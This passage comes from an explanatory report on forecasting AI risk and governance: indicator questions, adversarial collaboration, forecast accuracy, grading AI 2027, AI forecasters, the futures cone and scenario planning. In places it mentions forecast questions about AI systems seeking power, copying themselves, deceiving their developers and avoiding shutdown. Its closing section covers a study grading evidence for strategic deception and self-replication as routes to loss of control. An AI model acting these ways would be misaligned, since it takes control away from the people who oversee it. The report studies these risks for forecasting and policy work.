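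The superforecasters' judgements weren't very stable either. For the 2030 questions, the values from their quick answers had a correlation of 0.03 with the values from their longer answers two months later. In the quick answers that were available, every superforecaster gave the question about deep learning revenue no value, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. Values for the later questions were much more stable.

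### Did the interviews produce better questions?

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview-based questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative to the superforecasters than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by around 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

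Some of the popular questions, such as whether a language model would beat a top chess player, had almost no value as indicators of extinction. Understandably, people often forecast questions simply because they find them interesting. The comparison also favoured the interviews, because the researchers had shortlisted most of the 13 interview questions for their apparent value but chosen the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The average is also sensitive to one superforecaster, who gave the 25% answer to the question about people being shut out. Without that person, the ratio for 2030 would fall from nine to roughly six.

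The result is still encouraging, but the method takes a lot of work. Hickman describes an approach that takes much less, using a version of GPT-3.5 trained to write the indicator questions. At a small event in 2023, people rated the model's questions as more informative, on average, than those written by other participants, without knowing which were the model's. A larger test is needed to show whether this holds for questions about AI policy.

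### Combining several indicators

A forecaster can't just multiply the effects of several indicators, because they may all be signs of the same underlying danger. She has to estimate the risk for each combination of events.

Seven superforecasters estimated the extinction risk under each of the 16 combinations of outcomes for four of the most informative questions. Their estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four worrying events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Two of them had raised their overall estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, which increased the group's average to 0.94%. Working through the scenarios may have changed their minds, but so could months of AI news.

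### When an alarm changes the outcome

The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if developers tried to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 than if they didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such an event might also push governments and companies to take the risk seriously. A conditional forecast should include both what the event reveals about the technology and how people respond to it, so the experts' answers make sense if they thought the evidence of danger would outweigh the benefit of a stronger response.

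A forecasting question's resolution criteria determine which news should count as an alarm. One question requires an attempt to disable or destroy an AI system after it has done something like hacking or copying itself, so OpenAI's decision to cancel a release in September 2026 after internal tests wouldn't be enough on its own. A question about deceptive AI has a much lower bar, resolving "yes" if a leading lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if nobody was harmed.

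Most of the deadlines are in 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again as questions resolve, to see whether their estimates change as much as they predicted. There is some reason to doubt that they will. After AI matched a team of virologists, for instance, biosecurity experts' estimates of epidemic risk didn't rise as an earlier panel had predicted. Even if people change their minds as predicted, this would show only that they can predict their reactions, not that those reactions are right. In the meantime, anyone can forecast four of the most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

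### How much disagreement can early events settle?

Indicators could also help people who disagree about AI risk work out what would bring them closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this through an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views investigate their disagreement together. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI risk worked with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants a median of 31.

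Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In some cases, the debate contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

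The participants looked for cruxes, early events that would change their estimates substantially. A crux can matter to both sides without bringing them closer. The expected percentage-point gap between their estimates can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is. If they agree, the estimates each side would hold with and without the event, weighted by that likelihood, average to its current estimate, so the expected gap is at least as large as the current one.

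Suppose a concerned expert and a sceptic give these estimates:

| | Chance of the event | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned expert | 50% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The gap is now 24 points. It would grow to 29.5 if the event happened and shrink to 14.5 if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two sides' probabilities for the event using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 25% here. The expected gap is therefore 0.25 × 29.5 + 0.75 × 14.5, or about 18 points.

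The best real crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It had a much smaller effect, reducing the expected gap for the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. Several cruxes together might narrow the gap further, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that nobody measured how they were correlated, so their effects can't simply be added.

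Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of effort or understanding probably doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

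The two groups differed much less on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing and the loss of half the population. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would cause severe harm, and whether that harm would amount to extinction or permanent collapse. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. An event in 2030 is unlikely to settle either argument.

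The study on conditional trees found a similar split over which evidence mattered, but it isn't an independent confirmation. All eight of its superforecasters had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and its experts came from the same pool of candidates. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts, so neither study can separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior beliefs about AI.

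The two sides may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. One participant argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warrants the same response as a 25% chance. That is plausible for precautions with few downsides. But the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and a measure with serious downsides, such as a long pause in AI development, would be much harder to justify at that level than at 20%.

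## How accurate have forecasts about AI and its governance been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. Their record on what governments would do about AI is much smaller, too small to show whether they expect too much action or too little.

### Forecasts of AI capabilities

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the longest record. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, on subjects that include bioweapons, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group put on what actually happened on four AI measures:

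| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four events depend on how fast language models improve, so the forecasting errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of 1 in 500. If the events were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters' chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of their four probabilities.

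The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

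Individually, members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule. An official who receives a panel's forecast should therefore compare it with an extension of the current trend.

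The tournament's organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about long-run risks to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 resolved questions, a modest relationship could have gone undetected, but these scores don't support the claim that better forecasters are more worried or less worried than others.

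More recent LEAP forecasts have also looked too low. In late 2025, panellists forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That was years ahead of the forecast, though a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so AI improved less than the percentages suggest.

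In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast METR's time horizon at the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best system's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within 18 days of the survey's opening.

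These LEAP examples make forecasters look less accurate than a full tally might. A record score can only rise, so checking a December forecast in May can show that it was too low but not that it was too high.

Forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. In a survey run by AI Digest, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. One participant, who published her own results on Planned Obsolescence, was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. But by early March 2026, she considered her 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon clearly too conservative, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

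Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes two explanations for the underestimates. Some experts think they are a single correlated error, because AI capabilities tend to rise together, and that forecasters may do better from now on. Others suspect that the standard method is wrong for AI. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, but someone who trusted the single idea that more computing power reliably makes better models would have come closer. The tournament results fit both explanations, but they count against always assuming slow change, because extending the trend was hard to beat.

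### Forecasts of what governments would do

Only a few of the AI policy forecasts discussed so far have both a dated crowd probability and a clear outcome:

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Time left | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1% | 5½ months | No |
| AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025 (Robinhood) | About 1% | 2 weeks | No |
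| US limits on foreign access to some AI interfaces before 2026 (Metaculus) | 1.9% | 2 to 3 months | No known limits |

These three forecasts cover two events and aren't a random sample of the platforms' questions. None concerns a veto, a treaty or a pause.

The Brier scores are very good, at 0.0004 or better, but two events are too few to distinguish an excellent crowd from one that badly underestimated the chance of government action. If the events were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would have been an 81% chance that neither happened. At 30% each, that chance would still have been about half.

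To find out whether a crowd leans towards too much or too little action, an analyst would compare its average forecast with the share of events that happened. Suppose policy events of this kind happen 20% of the time. With n independent questions, the standard error of the observed share is:

√(0.2 × 0.8/n) = 0.4/√n

With 64 questions, a ten-point lean in the forecasts equals two standard errors. That is far fewer questions than an analyst would need to rank two good forecasters, so the platforms' archives might be enough to detect such a lean if someone collected every AI policy question in them. But the outcomes of US policy questions are often correlated, so 64 of them would provide less evidence than 64 independent questions.

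The analyst would also have to avoid counting too early. LEAP's question about a government restricting a model's initial public release could resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but "no" only after it. If she counted only the questions resolved so far, "yes" would be overrepresented, and she might wrongly conclude that forecasters had expected too little action.

Events in June 2026 hint that forecasters expected too little intervention. Neither the order against Anthropic nor OpenAI's delayed release clearly met the criteria of LEAP's question, whose writers had not foreseen the form that intervention would take. But these cases stand out because they happened, and there is no comparable list of interventions that people feared but that never came.

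Unusual government actions can also be missing from the forecasting record because the questions about them were annulled. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. If events that don't fit a question's wording are more likely to lead to an annulment, the remaining questions will make policy look more predictable than it is.

The closest thing to a large sample is Bosse and colleagues' own set of 1,499 questions about late 2025, which included 337 on regulatory and policy actions, 189 on the US government and public policy, and 150 on court cases and investigations. Across the whole set, the best AI system did much better than a forecaster who used the overall frequency as the probability for every question. This is good evidence that forecasters can predict near-term policy news in general, but weaker evidence about AI policy, where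 there are fewer precedents and the technology can change the politics within a few months.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing AI progress from 2025 onwards, in April 2025. In it, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. The overall timeline was close to the median forecast that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when they started writing.

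The AI 2027 scenario didn't give each event a probability, so there is no Brier score to calculate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, instead compares the pace of actual progress with the scenario's. If the scenario puts a milestone six months after publication and it arrives after nine, the pace is 6/9, or 67%. The AI Futures Project put overall progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

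The 65% depends on several choices:

| How to measure the pace | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average across categories of prediction | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% |
| Coding time horizon only, against a central run of the authors' April 2025 model | 104% |
| Coding time horizon only, against the graph they published | 66% |

Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors preferred to average across categories because they see computing power as less central than what AI systems can do. That choice is reasonable, and it gave them a lower grade. The two results for the time horizon differ because the published graph contained an error. A critic could fairly judge the authors by the graph that readers saw, but someone testing whether their model worked would use the corrected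 curve.

Some of the predictions in AI 2027 were well off. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas its forecasters now estimate that the lead among the top American companies is no more than two months. The revenue prediction was closer. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

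The qualitative grades depend even more on judgement. The authors acknowledge that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. Counting such easy predictions raises the share that came true without showing any foresight. The same problem affects the State of AI Report, an annual review that has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for unlikely predictions but poor for nearly certain ones, and readers can't tell which these were because the report doesn't give probabilities.

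The grading of *AI 2027* covers only 2025 and includes no predictions that a government would act. The scenario's main political events come later, including China nationalising its AI research in 2026. In March 2026, traders on a small play-money market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave this a 9% chance.

The AI Futures Project also wrote that major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had built an automated research engineer. Whether the June 2026 order against Anthropic contradicts this depends on what counts as "major" and on whether an automated research engineer existed by then. The order took a leading company's best models away from every customer, but it lasted only 18 days and left the company in charge of its own research. The AI Futures Project could defend the prediction after almost anything short of nationalisation, so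 it is hard to give the group much credit if the prediction holds.

As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes, Kokotajlo predicted in a 2021 scenario that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and it did so in late 2022. He was right about the policy, but his date was about a year and a half too late. This single case can't establish a pattern of predicting government action later than it comes.

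The end of 2026 offers a harder test of *AI 2027* than 2025 did. A model run at the scenario's pace gives an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by then, while LEAP's median expert expected 3.4 hours. METR measured just over 3 hours in May, so the horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December. On this measure, the scenario therefore looks much too fast, although its authors warn that long horizons are getting harder to measure.

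Their timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened slightly by August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, the project titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Why back-tests can flatter AI forecasters

The quickest way to test an AI forecasting system is a back-test. Researchers give the system questions whose answers are already known, tell it to answer as if the date were earlier, and compare its probabilities with the outcomes. They get thousands of results in a day instead of waiting months.

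Testing a forecasting system on past events risks leakage, when information from after the forecast date reaches the system. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or a search may return an article updated after the event but still carrying its old date. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to pretend they didn't know something differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know it.

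A little leakage can decide a close comparison. The same synthesis describes a system called AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on resolved questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Suppose the system would also have scored 0.111 without leakage. If it learned the answers to 3% of the questions and scored zero on those, its average would fall to 0.108.

The system's developers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. If the system reads 20 results for each question, and each has an independent 1.65% chance of containing later information, about 28% of questions will have at least one such result. Many of those results won't give away the answer, so the real effect may be small, but a lead of 0.003 is too narrow to be reliable given this uncertainty.

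A live test avoids the problem, because nobody knows the answers when the system makes its forecasts.

### Do AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

The best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence that AI systems are clearly more accurate is much weaker.

ForecastBench asks only about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the benchmark's best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and that a straight-line projection put parity in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable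 from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, made by Cassi AI, was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would not be unusual between equally good forecasters. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems, which answer different questions, relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every year. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

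Early rankings can also reverse. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but by April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

The benchmark's questions from prediction markets have another weakness. Forecasters are given the market price, so a system can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August did better than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none did, and 442 did worse. (With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would appear to beat the price by luck.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their near-tie may therefore show that both can tell when to keep an accurate market price, which is useful but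 isn't the same as being able to forecast without one.

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which its "Pro" forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period and the systems can't see the Pros' answers. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten Pros into one team and those of the best AI systems into another. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores on a yes-or-no question, so a negative number means that the AI team did worse:

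| Tournament | Questions | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the AI team typically assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The Pros won on 64% of the questions in 2026, but when the AI team won, it was often by a larger margin. Compared individually, nine of the ten Pros still ranked above every AI system.

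AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest held each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system came third in spring 2026, behind two people. In the summer contest, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of the questions was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

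The Cup is weaker evidence than the match against the Pros. It has about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. All the questions also resolve within about four months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches.

People underestimated this development too. LEAP's median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass its Pros in mid-2027. Neither forecast has failed, because AI systems have only matched the human forecasters so far, but the gap closed much faster than either suggested.

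A government could now get a cheap and fairly reliable AI forecast of whether a bill will pass this session. It should be more careful with forecasts of what the bill would do, or of AI in 2035. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in their tests about a year earlier, and that they thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. The same researchers said that telling the systems to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the systems raise their estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would change.

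## What do scenarios and the futures cone offer instead of probabilities?

Many planners doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on the state of AI in 2035, so they prepare for several futures. They describe each one in a scenario, a coherent account of one way the future could go, and usually don't assign it a probability. Scenario writers mostly want to test a plan or get people to question their assumptions, so they don't consider a scenario a failure just because it never happens.

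In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger distinguish predictive scenarios (what will happen) from explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (how to reach a chosen target). *AI 2027* was close to predictive, while the scenario sets governments use for planning are mostly explorative.

### From the cone of plausibility to the futures cone

The futures cone is a diagram that sorts futures into classes such as possible, plausible, probable and preferable. The cone starts at the present and widens because more futures are open further ahead.

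One early version of the futures cone came from the US Army, which was planning in 1986 where to station its forces over the following decades. Two officers, Stephen Rutz and Robert McEldowney, had the idea of a "cone of plausibility", and Charles Taylor, a futurist at the Army War College, developed it. Taylor's *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning* (1988) described four worlds for 2020, in which the active army ranged from 225,000 to 850,000 soldiers. A scenario belonged inside the cone if planners could trace a logical chain of causes and effects from the present to 2020 and back. Taylor wrote that the four worlds were neither forecasts nor predictions, and that none was meant to be the most likely.

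He put "wild cards" outside the cone. These were disruptive events that seemed implausible at the time, such as a major war or a worldwide depression. *Creating Strategic Visions* (Taylor, 1990) extended the cone into the past so that officers could trace a trend to its origin before projecting it forward.

The four familiar classes have a separate origin. Norman Henchey described possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures in 1978, and Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew them as a cone in 1994. Joseph Voros, a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia, began adapting their diagram in 2000 and learned of Taylor's only later. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) adds several classes, including "preposterous" for ideas that people refuse even to consider.

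### Where would a US-China treaty go?

Consider a binding treaty between the US and China, in force by 2035, that limits the training of frontier AI models and lets inspectors check compliance. Someone using Voros's definitions could place it in any of these classes:

| Class | Voros's meaning | What placing the treaty there commits the user to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preposterous | Ridiculous, impossible or "never" going to happen | The chance of a treaty is about zero |
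| Possible | Might happen, using knowledge that nobody has yet | Something is missing, such as a way to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets |
| Plausible | Could happen, given how we think the world works | Existing inspection methods and ordinary diplomacy could be enough |
| Probable | Likely to happen, usually judging by current trends | The treaty is likely, and there are trends to support this |
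| Projected | The default if the present simply continues | Nothing has to change course for the treaty to come about |
| Preferable | Ought to happen | The world would be better with the treaty, whatever its chances |

"Preferable" is a judgement of value, while the other classes are judgements of likelihood or knowledge. A campaigner can call the treaty both preferable and preposterous without contradiction. A general who thinks China would cheat might call the treaty probable and still hope it fails.

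The classes other than "preferable" are nested, so every probable future is also plausible and possible. If an official says only that the treaty is plausible, she could believe its chance is 3% or 90%.

The classes don't rank outcomes by probability either. A fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row is plausible in Voros's sense, because current knowledge explains how it could happen, but the chance is about one in a million. The treaty is only "possible" if it depends on an inspection method that nobody has invented, even if researchers have a 30% chance of inventing one by 2035.

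Users also disagree about what the cone shows. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility* recommends using the cone to show how likely a group believes its scenarios are, but Taylor had avoided using it that way. Hancock, in *Future thinking can pay off*, writes that the probable future "might be neither likely nor preferable", although Voros defines "probable" as likely. A reader told that a treaty is "in the plausible zone" therefore needs to know whose definition the writer used.

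The cone is more useful for running a discussion. Voros suggests starting with the projected future and working outward, because people give bolder answers when asked what impossible things might happen. Officials who consider the treaty preposterous could write a history of how it came about, and they might find that it only takes an accident that frightens both governments. Voros points out that the Moon landing moved through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. This is a good reason to review the placements regularly, but it doesn't show that preposterous ideas are likely to come true, since people tend to forget the ones that never did.

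### How to build a two-by-two

According to Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, scenario planning developed after the Second World War, and Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, refined it. A common version today is the two-by-two, which combines two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, into four scenarios.

The organisers begin with a decision and a date, such as which AI rules a government should have in place by 2035. They list the driving forces that could affect the decision, such as the cost of training models, the supply of chips and relations between the US and China. Forces that seem fairly predictable go into every scenario as background. The organisers then choose two of the remaining forces that matter a lot and are hard to predict, and turn each into an axis with two opposite ends. Combining the ends gives four scenarios. The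 axes should be reasonably independent, or one of the four will make little sense.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, chose the number of actors able to build frontier AI and the coherence of international AI governance. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire for its 2026 expert survey, names the four worlds:

| | Concentrated capability | Diffused capability |
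| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragmented governance | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |
| Coherent governance | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Scenario writers then describe how each world came about and what living in it is like. Some write more than four scenarios. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, has two main variables, the pace of AI progress and how centralised it is, but five scenarios with two endings each. In one scenario, AI progress stalls and a leading company bets on a huge final training run. If the run disappoints, investment collapses but people get cheap, useful AI. If it succeeds, an open model with similar abilities soon follows and hackers remove its safeguards.

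The last step is to test policies in each world. Suppose a government scores three policies from 0 to 10 in CFR's four worlds, and considers anything below 4 unacceptable:

| Policy | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License the leading developers | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Rely on international inspectors | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
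| Screen DNA orders and improve cyber defences | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Licensing works well if only two or three companies can build frontier models, but it fails if dozens can. Inspectors are useful only if the major countries accept common rules. Screening and cyber defences are never the best policy where capability is concentrated, but they are acceptable in every scenario because they don't depend on who builds the models.

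The scores depend on judgement as much as probabilities would, but someone who disagrees can point to a particular cell and explain why it is wrong.

### What CFR's experts expected

CFR ran its survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses, although only 237 respondents addressed every section. Respondents set two sliders, each running from 0 to 100, to show where they expected the world to be in 2035.

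On governance they mostly agreed. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a median of 29 for coherence, and more than 80% of answers were below 50. (The original slider ran the other way, with 0 for fully coherent governance, so anyone who compares the questionnaire with the results has to reverse the scale.)

Respondents split over whether capability would stay concentrated (about 46%) or spread (54%), and only 10% of answers fell between 40 and 60. Fewer than 20% expected either of the worlds with coherent governance, so at least 26% expected Contested Hegemony and at least 34% expected Fragmented Multipolarity.

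The sample probably affects the split. CFR recruited from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Answers also differed by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

CFR also asked how various events would shift these estimates if they happened within three years:

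| Event | Effect on capability | Effect on governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expected more concentration | More than 70% expected more coherence |
| Serious AI accident | More than 60% expected more concentration | More than 70% expected more coherence |
| US-China conflict | 53% expected more concentration | 53% expected more fragmentation |

Brandt and Segal were surprised that so many respondents thought a treaty would concentrate capability. They suggest that respondents may have had nuclear arms control in mind, where agreements aimed to limit the number of countries with the weapons. Someone who wants AI to be widely available might therefore hesitate to call a treaty preferable.

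The percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't show how large a shift anyone expected. The answers are also conditional forecasts. A treaty within three years would be a sign that Washington and Beijing were already getting along better, which could make governance more coherent even if the treaty itself achieved little.

CFR's summary overstates one of the survey's findings. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, write that more than 70% consider an accident the most likely trigger for change. But CFR asked respondents what effect an accident would have if it happened, not which trigger was most likely. A respondent could expect a huge effect from an accident that she thought had a 1% chance of happening.

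### Why a slider position isn't a probability

The experts' median slider position was 29, which isn't the same as a 29% chance of coherent governance. Suppose one expert is sure that countries will end up with a few weak common rules, and another gives a 29% chance to full coherence and a 71% chance to complete fragmentation. Both could reasonably put the slider at 29. CFR asked separately how confident the experts were, but only in words such as "slightly" and "very". Reading the 29 as a probability would be similar to the mistake LEAP's organisers made when they reported a predicted share of votes as a probability.

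The 54% is the share of respondents who expected capability to spread, and it isn't the probability of that outcome either. If every respondent had thought spread was 60% likely and had chosen the more likely outcome, the share would have been 100%.

CFR also didn't define the middle of the capability slider. It described one end as two or three actors and the other as dozens. Suppose two experts both expect ten actors, and both take the ends to mean 3 and 48. An expert who thinks in differences would answer 16, because ten is 7/45 of the way from 3 to 48. One who thinks in multiples would answer 43, because going from 3 to 10 takes 43% of the doublings needed to reach 48. Brandt and Segal acknowledge that different ideas of diffusion may explain part of the split.

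For the same reason, nobody will be able to score these answers in 2035. One other survey question is much closer to a forecast. CFR asked how likely it is that a multilateral treaty with binding obligations on frontier AI, and with verification or enforcement, will be in force by 2035. An adjudicator could settle that question, but respondents had to choose from five phrases ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

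### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Some researchers use "plausible" to grade evidence instead of futures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate.

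Three of the researchers independently judged each study on three points: whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the test. For each point they chose "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Fixed rules then turned the three ratings into a label:

| Ratings | Study supports the risk | Study counts against it |
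| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly "reasonable", none "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly "caution", none "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |

One low rating can therefore outweigh two high ones. A study rated "reasonable" twice and "insufficient" once is speculative, while a study rated "caution" three times is weakly plausible.

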